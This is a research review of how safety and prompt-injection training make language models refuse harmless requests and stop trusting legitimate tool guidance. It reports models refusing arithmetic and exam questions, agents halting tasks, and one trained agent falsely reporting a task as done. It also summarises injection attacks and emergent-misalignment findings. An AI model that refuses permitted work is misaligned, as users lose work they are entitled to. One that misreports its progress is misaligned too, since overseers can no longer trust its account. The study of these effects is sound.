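Xhonneux and colleagues counted refusals of ordinary prompts by giving their 5,700 MMLU questions to several models in conversation mode. The four models they started with refused none. They then trained these models with two methods, both of which attack the embeddings. The unlikelihood version uses the "toward" and "away" terms and adds training on everyday chats. The preference version works more like DPO. It doesn't use everyday chats, but it discourages the model from moving far from its original probabilities.

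| Starting model | Refusals before | After unlikelihood version | After preference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 20 | not reported |
| Zephyr-7B | 0 | 217 | not reported |

Zephyr + R2D2 refused 308 of the questions (5.4%), and the retrained Zephyr-7B refused 217 (3.8%). The second result is better evidence because it compares the same model before and after retraining, and Zephyr-7B refused none of the questions before. R2D2's training began from the Mistral 7B base model, so Zephyr-7B is closely related to it but was not its starting point.

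These refusals extend well beyond requests for help making bombs. Some MMLU subjects, such as computer security and virology, touch on sensitive matters, and the published totals are not broken down by subject. But every refused prompt is an exam question, which a student would expect a model to answer.

Even so, Phi-3 Mini and Zephyr-7B probably learned different cues for refusal rather than one general tendency to refuse. Xhonneux and colleagues also gave the models their 40 harmless commands. After the unlikelihood training, Phi-3 Mini answered 26 of the 40, down from 39, yet it refused only 20 of the 5,700 exam questions. The retrained Zephyr-7B answered nearly all the commands but refused ten times as many exam questions as Phi-3 Mini. If both models had just become more reluctant to answer, the one that refused more commands should also have refused more exam questions.

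The refusal counts lack a control. Xhonneux and colleagues trained some models without attacks and found that this gave them no extra protection, but they report only exam accuracy and attack success for those models. Other parts of the fine-tuning may therefore have caused some of the refusals, though this is not very likely given how the refusals are worded in training.

### How R2D2 could refuse exam questions and still score well

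The group that built R2D2 concluded that adversarial training could make a model much more robust while preserving its general performance. Their evidence was MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, on which R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scored 6.5. This result and the finding that the model refuses to tell a story can both be true, though they seem to conflict.

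An average score can hide many refusals. R2D2 refused 5.4% of MMLU questions. If it would have got about 62% of those right, as it did for the exam as a whole, the refusals lowered its score by only 0.054 × 62 ≈ 3.3 points. That is a small drop, but an assistant that refused harmless questions this often would infuriate users. Even this drop disappears in the usual exam format, which omits the chat template.

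MT-Bench does use the chat template, so the format cannot explain R2D2's respectable score there. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute the score to the wording of the prompts, since a benchmark with few blunt commands would rarely trigger R2D2's refusals.

R2D2's measured loss also depends on which model it is compared with. Xhonneux and colleagues measured MT-Bench scores of 5.74 for R2D2 and 7.28 for Zephyr-7B, which came from the same base model and similar chat data. Against this more similar model, R2D2 lost about a point and a half instead of half a point. The claim that it preserved its performance was therefore somewhat overstated, even on the test its builders chose.

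### Deployed models

Researchers often train their models for only a few hours on a small budget. Companies can put far more effort into reducing unnecessary refusals, and several have succeeded. Cui and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet refused 94.4% of the OR-Bench hard set, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8% and accepted only slightly more harmful prompts (3.0%, up from 0.3%). Between the March 2023 and January 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals of the hard set fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but acceptance of harmful prompts rose from 5.3% to 37.9%.

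Across the models in OR-Bench, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This seems to conflict with the near-zero correlation in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*. One possible reason is that OR-Bench derives its harmless prompts from harmful ones, so both kinds share topics and phrasing, and a model that reacts to these will tend to refuse both. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception, refusing 96.5% of the harmful prompts but only 12.7% of the hard set of harmless ones. However, it was also one of the three models that voted on which prompts were harmless, which may have lowered its refusal rate on that set.

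By 2025 the published over-refusal rates for some deployed models were tiny. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests, or eight in every 10,000. This rate isn't directly comparable with the LAT model's 99%, because Anthropic used its own prompts and the LAT model was tested on prompts that had made older models refuse. For Claude 3 Opus, switching from the full OR-Bench set to the hard one multiplied the refusal rate by ten.

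A model can have a low overall refusal rate and still have a very high one on a hard subset. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts, and a model that refused all 1,319 in its hard subset and nothing else would have an overall rate of 1.6%. Anthropic measured its 0.08% rate on different prompts, so that rate doesn't limit how much of the hard subset its model might refuse. If Anthropic had measured the same rate on the full OR-Bench set, the model could have refused at most 64 prompts, and so no more than 5% of the hard subset.

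Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests on Anthropic's test. Since a refusal rate can't be below zero, safety tuning can't have raised the model's rate on that test by more than 0.08 percentage points, whatever the model was like beforehand. Extensive safety tuning therefore doesn't have to produce widespread refusals of harmless requests.

It is harder to say the same of adversarial training in particular, since companies rarely describe their training in enough detail. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker and saw no sign of extra refusals, but it used its own tests. The most useful open example is the preference version of Phi-3 Mini. Three kinds of attack that had worked on the original model 12.5% to 40% of the time failed on all 40 harmful requests, and the success rate of a fourth fell from 85% to 17.5%. The trained model refused 2 of the 5,700 exam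 questions and 4 of the 40 blunt commands, compared with 0 and 1 for the original. So adversarial training can make a model much harder to attack with very little effect on ordinary prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues did not test this model on a set like OR-Bench, so we don't know whether it also avoided the LAT model's trouble with near-miss prompts.

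## Why refusal spreads and how training data limits it

Safety tuning could lead a model to refuse harmless requests in two ways. The model may learn to refuse when it sees cues, such as topics or turns of phrase, that happened to accompany the harmful requests in its training data. Or training may strengthen an internal feature that drives refusals of every kind, or make the assistant character that the model imitates more suspicious. Only this second kind of change would amount to general wariness.

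### Harmless words in harmful requests

Most harmful requests contain a lot of harmless wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video. A model that learns to refuse this request may also learn to associate "create a video" and "can you help me" with refusing. Xue and colleagues call these harmless phrases refusal triggers.

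They trained models to minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\sum_{i}\ell(x_h^i,y_r^i)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{j}\ell(x_b^j,y_a^j)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful request whose target reply is a refusal $y_r$, and $x_b$ is a harmless request whose target reply is a helpful answer $y_a$. As in the LAT formula, the loss $\ell$ is large for improbable replies. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1$, the harmless requests have no effect on training, and the model learns only to refuse.

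Xue and colleagues extracted the triggers by having GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful request, then rewrite the request with those events but without the harmful intent. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it. For example, a question about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became a question about how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

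GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels. The first kept every detail, and the second could drop one (in this example, the word "legally"). The third could drop any number, which here left only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office. The table shows how often an "uncensored" Llama 3, a version already modified to stop refusing, refused each kind of prompt before and after the safety training.

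| Prompt | Before | After, α = 0.2 | After, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Same details, new wording | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

New wording alone made almost no difference to refusals, so the model was not reacting to exact phrases. Dropping details reduced refusals at $\alpha=0.2$, consistent with the cue explanation. But the model still refused the vaguest prompts 45% of the time, up from 2%, so either the cues are very broad or something else also causes refusals. At $\alpha=1$, distance hardly affected refusals, which is unsurprising because the model had no examples of when to answer.

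Xue and colleagues also took a Llama 2 chat model that they had trained to refuse and compared its activations on the triggers with its activations on requests from Koala, a collection of everyday chat prompts. The activations were closer to those on the triggers for requests the model refused than for requests it answered.

This is weaker evidence for learned cues than it seems. The comparison used activations from later layers at the last token of the prompt, which partly reflect the reply the model is about to give. Two prompts could look alike there just because the model is about to refuse both. Measuring the similarity in the model before its safety training would avoid this problem.

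Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer a reason why resemblance should matter at all. When a model learns to refuse prompt $x$, the probability that it refuses another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity score:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse}\mid x')\;\propto\;K(x',x)$$

The score $K$ is high when the model's outputs on the two prompts depend on its weights in similar ways, so that an update for one prompt also affects the other. Lu and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies. Near-miss prompts were highly similar to harmful ones throughout the training the researchers tracked, which is consistent with refusals spreading to them because of that similarity.

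The probability of refusal also rose for ordinary prompts. In the smallest Qwen model, it reached about 10% for prompts such as "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" in the early and middle parts of training. Most of these prompts would still have received an answer, so a simple count of refusals would have missed much of the change. The measure slightly overstates refusal, because its list of refusal openings includes "No," which can also begin a good answer. Still, the result makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. If similarity is a matter of degree, training a model to refuse questions about bombs can also make it slightly more likely to refuse a question about hurricanes.

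### Refused arithmetic

The hardest case for the cue explanation comes from the same uncensored Llama 3. Xue and colleagues trained it to refuse harmful requests, with two different sets of harmless examples alongside: about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and 248 built from the refusal triggers.

| Harmless test prompts | Before | With Alpaca | With trigger-matched data |
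|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| SQL-1K (database tasks) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Koala (everyday chat) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| OR-Bench hard set | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

The model in Xue and colleagues' experiment refused 96% of school arithmetic problems, far more than the roughly 5% of exam questions that R2D2 refused. However, they counted refusals with a keyword search. The search found none before training, which suggests that normal solutions don't contain the keywords. Most of the arithmetic refusals are therefore probably real, but nobody reports having read them.

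Some of the other baselines look odd. The Llama 2 chat model in the same paper reportedly refused only 4.9% of the OR-Bench hard set before training, whereas Cui and colleagues measured 96% for a larger Llama 2. The difference in size probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The starting model is also unusual because its refusals had been trained out, and putting them back may work more crudely than a developer's normal safety tuning. No copy was trained on Alpaca alone. However, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its lightweight fine-tunes of seven chat models, so Alpaca alone probably didn't cause the extra refusals.

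Resemblance to harmful requests can't easily explain the arithmetic result. A problem about sharing apples has very little in common with a request to burgle an office. If refusals depended only on resemblance, the model should have refused more everyday chat than arithmetic, but it refused 57% of chat prompts and 96% of arithmetic problems. Xue and colleagues point out that database terms such as "drop", "inject" and "execute" sound dangerous. That may help explain the SQL refusals, but it doesn't explain the arithmetic ones.

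A different kind of cue might explain why the model refused arithmetic problems. In training, it only had to distinguish harmful examples from Alpaca examples, and the two sets probably differ in style and subject as well as in harm. A rule like "answer what looks like Alpaca and refuse everything else" could fit the training data about as well as "refuse what is harmful", and would lead the model to refuse arithmetic. Trigger-matched data blocks this shortcut because each harmless example shares most of its content with a harmful one. This could be why 248 examples derived from harmful requests were enough to make the model do arithmetic again. This explanation is only a guess, but an easy way to test it would be to rewrite the arithmetic problems in the style of Alpaca instructions and see whether the model answers them.

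The training method also matters. With Alpaca as the harmless data, an uncensored Qwen2.5 refused 30.4% of the arithmetic problems. The Llama 2 chat model, trained on refusals that begin with a few compliant words, refused 51.2%. When Xue and colleagues trained the uncensored Llama 3 by reinforcement learning instead, it refused none of the arithmetic problems but still refused 98.5% of the OR-Bench hard set. The reinforcement learning included a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs, which may have preserved its ordinary answers.

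So a model can refuse nearly every prompt in the hard set, as the LAT model did, and still answer every arithmetic problem.

### A shared refusal feature

If arithmetic has no dangerous cues, perhaps training strengthened refusal itself. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found an internal feature that could work this way. They ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference:

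$$\mathbf{r}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The resulting vector is the refusal direction. When Arditi and colleagues added it to the activations for harmless instructions, chat models began refusing them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. If safety training pushed every input along the refusal direction, general over-refusal would look like this. The experiment does not show that safety training does so, since the researchers added the vector themselves.

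Other kinds of refusal seem to share some of this mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for 11 categories of refusal, including safety refusals, requests with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differ considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (identical directions would score 1), but adding any of them made the model refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. With the safety direction removed, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety, so changing that direction alone would not control every refusal.

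Some direct evidence also points against a simple shared shift. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that, along the refusal direction, wrongly refused harmless prompts overlap with prompts that the model answered. If a general push in that direction had caused the refusals, these prompts should sit close to the harmful ones that the model refused.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A real shift after safety tuning could therefore mean that a model rates arithmetic as more harmful than before, or that it rates arithmetic correctly and refuses anyway. Refusal counts would be the same in both cases.

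*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a broader effect in models trained both to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions whose answers they did not know. When the safety training came first, the models lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers. The reverse order avoided both losses. This suggests that the two kinds of refusal training can combine to suppress good answers, but because the loss depended on their order, safety training alone did not make it inevitable.

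Adversarial training can target the refusal direction without causing more over-refusal than ordinary refusal training. Yu and colleagues removed the direction from a model's activations while training it to refuse harmful requests, so the model had to learn to refuse without it. Mistral 7B complied with 92.4% of the safe XSTest prompts before training, and with 88.4% after either this method or ordinary refusal training on the same data. But GCG attacks succeeded 57.5% of the time after ordinary training and 16.6% of the time after adversarial training.

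In this case, the adversarial part of the training made the model much more robust, with no measured increase in needless refusals. But the data included 150 XSTest prompts with helpful answers, so the model had been trained on prompts much like those in the test.

### A change of character

The shift could also be broader than refusal. Narrow training can change a model's behaviour well outside the task, so a model trained on thousands of attacks might learn to imitate an assistant who is suspicious of everyone.

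Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, most of them unrelated to code. Its answers included recommendations of illegal acts and statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

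Copies trained on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning in general was not responsible. Copies trained on the same insecure code also did not change if the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent made the difference. The model may have learned what sort of assistant would slip a vulnerability into someone's program.

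*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account with an intervention on a small set of internal directions, present before fine-tuning, that produce the broad misbehaviour. Blocking these directions during training cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without this fine-tuning produced a share of up to 45.4%. The explanation is still not settled, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists competing accounts based on a hidden persona, on the intent implied by the data and on the training process itself.

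These experiments concern harmful behaviour rather than caution. They show that training can change a model's character, so it is worth looking for such a change in safety-tuned models, but they do not show that training on refusals causes one. Refusals might reveal less about character than secret sabotage does, since a trusting assistant would also refuse to help build a bomb.

Even the insecure-code models responded to cues, giving more misaligned answers when Betley and colleagues asked for replies in a code format that resembled the training data. A model can therefore change in general and also learn to respond to a specific cue. Researchers could test for something similar with caution by finding internal directions that adversarial training strengthens, blocking them during training, and checking whether the model goes back to answering ordinary prompts while still refusing harmful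 ones.

### What happens when the data changes

Remedies for over-refusal provide a more direct test, because each one changes a particular part of the training. The table gives results without and then with each of four remedies. The studies used different tests and judges, so the sizes of their improvements can't be compared.

| Remedy | Model | Harmless prompts not answered | Harmful or adversarial prompts that succeeded |
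|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-matched harmless data (Xue and colleagues) | Uncensored Llama 3 8B | Arithmetic: 95.75% → 0.99%; OR-Bench hard set: 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
| Harmless prompts framed like jailbreaks (Gupta and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Plain: 32.0% → 14.3%; jailbreak-like: 83.8% → 49.0% | 2.1% → 5.1% |
| Explanations without refusal statements (Kim and Kim) | Llama 3.1 8B base | XSTest: 61% → 29% | 2% → 6% |
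| Separating near-miss from harmful prompts (Lu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B base | OR-Bench hard set: 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |

The success of trigger-matched data supports the explanation that models learn cues for refusal, where a cue is anything that separates the harmful training examples from the harmless ones. Xue and colleagues also built harmless data from reworded triggers. As this data moved further from the harmful requests, refusals of everyday chat rose from 21.1% to 54.6% and then 60.3%. A general shift towards refusal would not obviously depend on how closely the harmless data matched the harmful requests.

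The fix is incomplete. According to the paper's text, refusals fall below their starting level, but its tables show this in only two of 20 comparisons. On the OR-Bench hard set, Llama 3 still refused 59.2% of the prompts after the fix, compared with 16.8% before any safety training.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, sampled 64 replies from the chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and kept the prompts that worked sometimes but not always. They then trained the model on half of these prompts, using its own safe replies as targets. Its refusal rate on plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32–36%, depending on which half they used. A control trained on the same number of ordinary prompts refused 4.7%.

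This is some of the clearest evidence that adversarial data can make refusals spread beyond prompts that look like attacks. The "plain" prompts have no jailbreak framing, but they may still mention sensitive topics, unlike arithmetic questions. Gupta and colleagues also used a single random seed and two models from the same family.

Gupta and colleagues next alternated the jailbreaks with harmless prompts in the same style, such as elaborate role-play with an innocent purpose. The model then refused fewer of the harmless prompts in that style, as one would expect if it had been using the style as a cue. But refusals of plain harmless prompts also fell by more than half. Those prompts lack the style, so some refusals must have come from a broader cue or a general tendency to refuse, which the model unlearned in part by practising answering. They argue that plain harmless prompts would have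 been less useful in the mix, but they did not test this, so the jailbreak style may not have been essential.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) changed the replies to harmful prompts rather than the harmless data. A typical safety reply opens with a stock refusal and then explains what is wrong with the request. They trained some models on the full reply and others on the explanation alone, using 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests in each case. Models trained on full replies complied with 39% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 71% for those trained on explanations alone. Explanations that named the specific danger raised compliance to 80%. The models trained on explanations alone were about as resistant to jailbreaks as those trained on full replies.

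This is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal data gives a model a suspicious character. The explanations express just as much concern about harm with or without "I'm sorry, but I can't help". When Kim and Kim replaced the refusal with a fixed "Thank you for asking!", which is unlikely to teach suspicion, compliance was still only 44%. More likely, a fixed opening lets the model choose between two standard kinds of reply at the first word, before it has to say anything about the request, and superficial cues are enough to make that choice.

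To test such cues directly, they attached the refusal statement only to training requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions about shooting fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance on most other topics was unaffected. The same pattern held for "drug", "kill" and "steal", although each result is based on 50 questions and the drop for "kill" was only three questions.

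Money was an exception, because compliance with harmless questions about it fell from 60% to 42% even when the refusals were attached to a different word. The chosen word can't explain this substantial spillover, although Kim and Kim describe performance outside the chosen topic as comparable.

Stock refusals also made little difference to their models' arithmetic scores on GSM8K, which were about 56% with the refusals and 57% without. The test prompt included eight worked examples, which would discourage refusals. The models started as base models, with no established assistant character or refusal habits to strengthen, so a shift of that kind might be easier to produce in a finished chat model.

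Before safety training, Lu and colleagues trained the model to form different internal representations of near-miss and harmful prompts. Llama 3 8B then complied with 85% of the OR-Bench hard set, compared with 59% after safety training alone. Adding the same near-miss prompts to the safety data also gave 59%, so the extra examples alone don't explain the improvement. However, judges preferred the standard model's answers slightly more often.

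In the smallest Qwen model, the separation also stopped the rise in refusal probability for ordinary prompts. The similarity account does not predict this, because the extra training greatly reduced the similarity between near-miss and harmful prompts but changed the other similarities only slightly. Either small changes in similarity affect refusal more than the theory predicts, or learning to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones also restrains a more general tendency to refuse.

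## Measuring distrust of tool results and drift in ordinary answers

Safety tuning can change a model a lot without making it refuse anything. The clearest examples come from training against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI agent reads through its tools. An agent that mistakes these instructions for its user's wishes may send private documents to the attacker.

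But tool outputs also contain instructions that an agent should follow. For example, a checkout page may require the customer to log in first, or an error message may give the correct name of a record. A model that had learned the shortcut of ignoring every instruction in tool outputs would still accept every task, so counting refusals would not detect the change.

### Drift in ordinary answers

Output drift is the change in a model's next-token probabilities on the same text after training. To measure it, Dhouib and colleagues took 500 questions from four public sets of trivia, science and school arithmetic. They kept only questions that Google's Gemma-4-12B-it answered correctly, and dropped any that might provoke a refusal or a guarded reply. They then fed the original model's answers through each trained copy and compared the two models' probabilities for each next token. They didn't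 let each copy write its own answer because the texts would have diverged after the first different word, and the probabilities would no longer have been comparable.

Let $h$ be a question plus the answer so far, $\mathcal{H}$ the set of all such beginnings, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the trained copy. The forward drift is

$$\Delta_{\text{fwd}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\;\sum_{v}p_0(v\mid h)\,\ln\frac{p_0(v\mid h)}{p_\theta(v\mid h)}$$

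The inner sum runs over every possible next token $v$ and is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Forward drift is large when the copy gives almost no probability to tokens that were likely under the original. Reverse drift, which swaps the two models in the formula, is large when the copy gives high probability to tokens that had almost none under the original.

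Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry", and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the copy gives "Sure" 0.4 and "Sorry" 0.6. The forward divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}\approx0.112-0.091\approx0.020$$

and the reverse divergence is also about 0.020. A copy that moved the other way, to 0.6 for "Sure" and 0.4 for "Sorry", would get exactly the same scores. KL divergence measures how far a model has moved, but not whether it has become more cautious or less.

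Dhouib and colleagues trained three copies of Gemma on the same 5,000 tool-use conversations with planted injections, changing only the training method. Supervised fine-tuning raised the probability of a fixed reply. DPO trained the model to prefer a reply to the real task over a reply to the injection. In self-distillation, the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model that reads each conversation without the injection. The student reads the same conversation, sometimes with the injection, and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities either way. The table also shows results with twice the training data.

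| Method | Forward drift | Reverse drift | Forward, 10,000 examples | Reverse, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.0609 | 0.0773 |
| DPO | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.0370 | 0.0402 |
| Self-distillation | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |

Forward drift was 44 times larger for supervised fine-tuning than for self-distillation, and 29 times larger for DPO. In the two-token example, a divergence of 0.0010 means one token's probability moved from 50% to about 52%, and a divergence of 0.044 means it moved to about 65%. The real averages probably combine many tokens whose probabilities hardly changed with a few whose probabilities changed a lot.

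All three copies saw the same attacks, so the differences between them come mostly from the training method. Self-distillation has an advantage on this test because its training loss is the same kind of divergence that the test measures. But the self-distilled copy was trained on tool-use conversations and also stayed close to the original model on trivia and arithmetic, which the loss didn't guarantee.

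The experiment has no control model fine-tuned on the same conversations without injections, so some or all of the drift from the other two methods might come from fine-tuning on new text rather than from learning to resist attacks. Dhouib and colleagues also don't claim that drift made their models worse at anything.

To test for wariness, researchers would need a measure that shows whether a model has become more or less trusting. One option is to use paired replies like those in *TrustMI*, where both replies do the task but only one relies on the user's unverified claim. If safety training lowers the probability of the trusting reply relative to the other one, and a control fine-tune doesn't, the model has moved towards distrust. None of these studies reports such a test.

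### Unfinished tasks

The first behavioural evidence is the password change described earlier, in which a defended model asked the user for a code it could have looked up. Dhouib and colleagues give ten more examples. In one, the agent has to open a course for enrolment, and the tool returns a message that the syllabus must be published first. The original Gemma publishes the syllabus and opens the course, but the copy trained with SecAlign++, an existing defence based on DPO, asks the user whether to publish the syllabus.

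Models trained with SecAlign++ failed to finish six of the 11 tasks, and those trained with supervised fine-tuning finished none. The original models finished every task, as did those trained with RAISED, which combines self-distillation with practice tasks that the model writes for itself. But Dhouib and colleagues chose or designed tasks on which at least one defence failed, so, as they acknowledge, the examples don't show how common the problem is.

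"Distrust" is also a poor name for many of these failures. On the password task, the copy trained by supervised fine-tuning never read the code but reported that it had finished. It made similar false claims in three of its other six failures on Gemma. Distrust might lead an assistant to ignore an instruction in an email, but it doesn't explain why the assistant would tell the user that the job was done.

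### How often it happens

Benchmarks with no attacks in them give the nearest thing to a rate. AgentDojo has 97 tasks in simulated workplace, banking, travel and messaging apps. The original Gemma completed 84.5% of them, the SecAlign++ copies 77.3% and the RAISED copies 83.5%, averaged over three training runs for each defence. The SecAlign++ copies therefore completed about seven fewer tasks than the original, and the RAISED copies about one fewer.

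AgentDojo is not a very good test of tool-result distrust, however. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. Even if the SecAlign++ model had failed all six because of distrust, that would not fully account for its loss of seven tasks.

Li and colleagues built a more suitable benchmark, also called AgentDyn, with 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent must encounter to finish it. SecAlign++ lowered Gemma's completion rate on these tasks from 61.7% to 45.6%, or by about ten tasks, while RAISED lowered it to 60.0%.

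Dhouib and colleagues also tested the SecAlign++ copies on five other tool-use benchmarks. Scores rose on four, including from 55.9 to 66.0 on a set of workplace tasks, and fell by one point on the fifth, so a general loss of skill with tools doesn't explain the AgentDyn result well. The losses were concentrated in tasks where agents had to follow guidance in tool outputs, as we would expect if the model distrusted tool results. But AgentDyn tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps compared with 3.5 for AgentDojo, so the model may have become worse at long tasks. Someone would have to read the ten or so lost runs to tell which explanation is right.

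Changing the training data helps test the shortcut explanation. In RAISED, the model writes practice tasks in which a tool output reveals a necessary step, a way to recover from an error, or unfinished work. Some of the legitimate guidance is worded like an injection, so the model can't decide what to ignore from the wording alone. When Dhouib and colleagues stopped steering the model towards writing such tasks, completion fell from 83.5% to 80.8% on AgentDojo and from 60.0% to 56.7% on AgentDyn. Both drops are small, and the second is not much larger than the spread between training runs, but they are in the direction one would expect if the model had been learning to ignore guidance. Similarly, harmless examples matched to refusal triggers reduced over-refusal.

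### Other studies of benign tool use

The losses are much larger in *PIPETTE* (2026), which reports results for two small models trained on attacks that had fooled them. One method was supervised fine-tuning on the original model's own correct actions, and the other was reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. Both methods included clean tasks to preserve ability, but supervised fine-tuning still reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama 3.1 8B completed from 40.2% to about 16%.

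*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no loss on attack-free tasks. It modifies DPO so that the target is the original model's behaviour on the clean input, as in self-distillation. It also trains on much stronger attacks, keeping the best of 240 attempts against a Llama model for each example. It then reuses these attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows the share of attack-free tasks completed before and after each kind of training. Meta-SecAlign uses the same recipe as SecAlign++.

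| Model | Training | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | SecAlign++ | 84.5% → 77.3% | 61.7% → 45.6% | Dhouib and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 12B | RAISED | 84.5% → 83.5% | 61.7% → 60.0% | Dhouib and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | SecAlign++ | 48.5% → 50.2% | 25.0% → 22.2% | Dhouib and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SecAlign++ | 88.7% → 88.7% | 66.7% → 70.0% | Dhouib and colleagues |
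| Qwen3.6-27B | Meta-SecAlign | 89.7% → 87.6% | 71.7% → 76.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecPO | 89.7% → 90.7% | 71.7% → 71.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3 4B | Supervised fine-tuning | 61.9% → 49.5–53.6% | not reported | *PIPETTE* |
| Qwen3 4B | Reinforcement learning | 61.9% → 54.6–60.8% | not reported | *PIPETTE* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 40.2% → 15.5–16.5% | not reported | *PIPETTE* |
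| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | 40.2% → 25.8–29.9% | not reported | *PIPETTE* |

Each AgentDyn task is worth 1.7 points, so most of the small changes amount to one to three tasks and mean little. The large losses are all in models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. SecAlign++ harmed Gemma but not Qwen3.8, so the starting model matters as well as the method. Larger models may be better at learning to ignore only the malicious instructions, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

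In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) also used self-distillation on Qwen3.6-27B and report that the trained model stayed within a few points of the undefended one. When Chen and colleagues tested this method with the model's reasoning switched on, the trained model completed 93.8% of the AgentDojo tasks, against 92.8% for the original. Results from three methods that aim to match the original model's behaviour on clean inputs therefore all indicate that a model can resist injection without losing much ordinary usefulness.

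An unchanged score does not prove that a model still follows guidance. Chen and colleagues illustrate their AgentDyn result with a user who asks the agent to check the rating of some new shoes and buy another pair if it is below 4.0. The defended model finds a rating of 3.2 and buys a better pair. But the user had already told it what to do, and the tools supplied only ratings and prices. The example shows that the model uses facts from tool outputs, which it could do even if it ignored every instruction in them. The full benchmark is a better test. The original and defended models each completed 43 of its 60 tasks, though not necessarily the same 43.

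The biggest change is in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues measured 10% on AgentDyn for Llama 3.3 70B and 55% for its Meta-SecAlign version. Defensive training is unlikely to make a model five times better at shopping and managing software. The original model probably had trouble with something else, such as the format for calling tools, so this comparison is weak evidence about trust.

Among deployed models, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. After reading the runs, they attributed much of the gap to excessive refusals. This suggests the problem extends beyond small research models, but without an earlier version of the same model to compare, we can't tell which part of its training was responsible.

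### Separating distrust from deference and lost skill

An agent that stops halfway may distrust the tool output, be deferring to the user before an important step, or no longer know how to continue. Li and colleagues found that even undefended agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, for instance when a task needed a code sent by email, so they added an instruction to complete everything without asking. The instruction made AgentDyn workable but probably hides some of the deference that defensive training might add.

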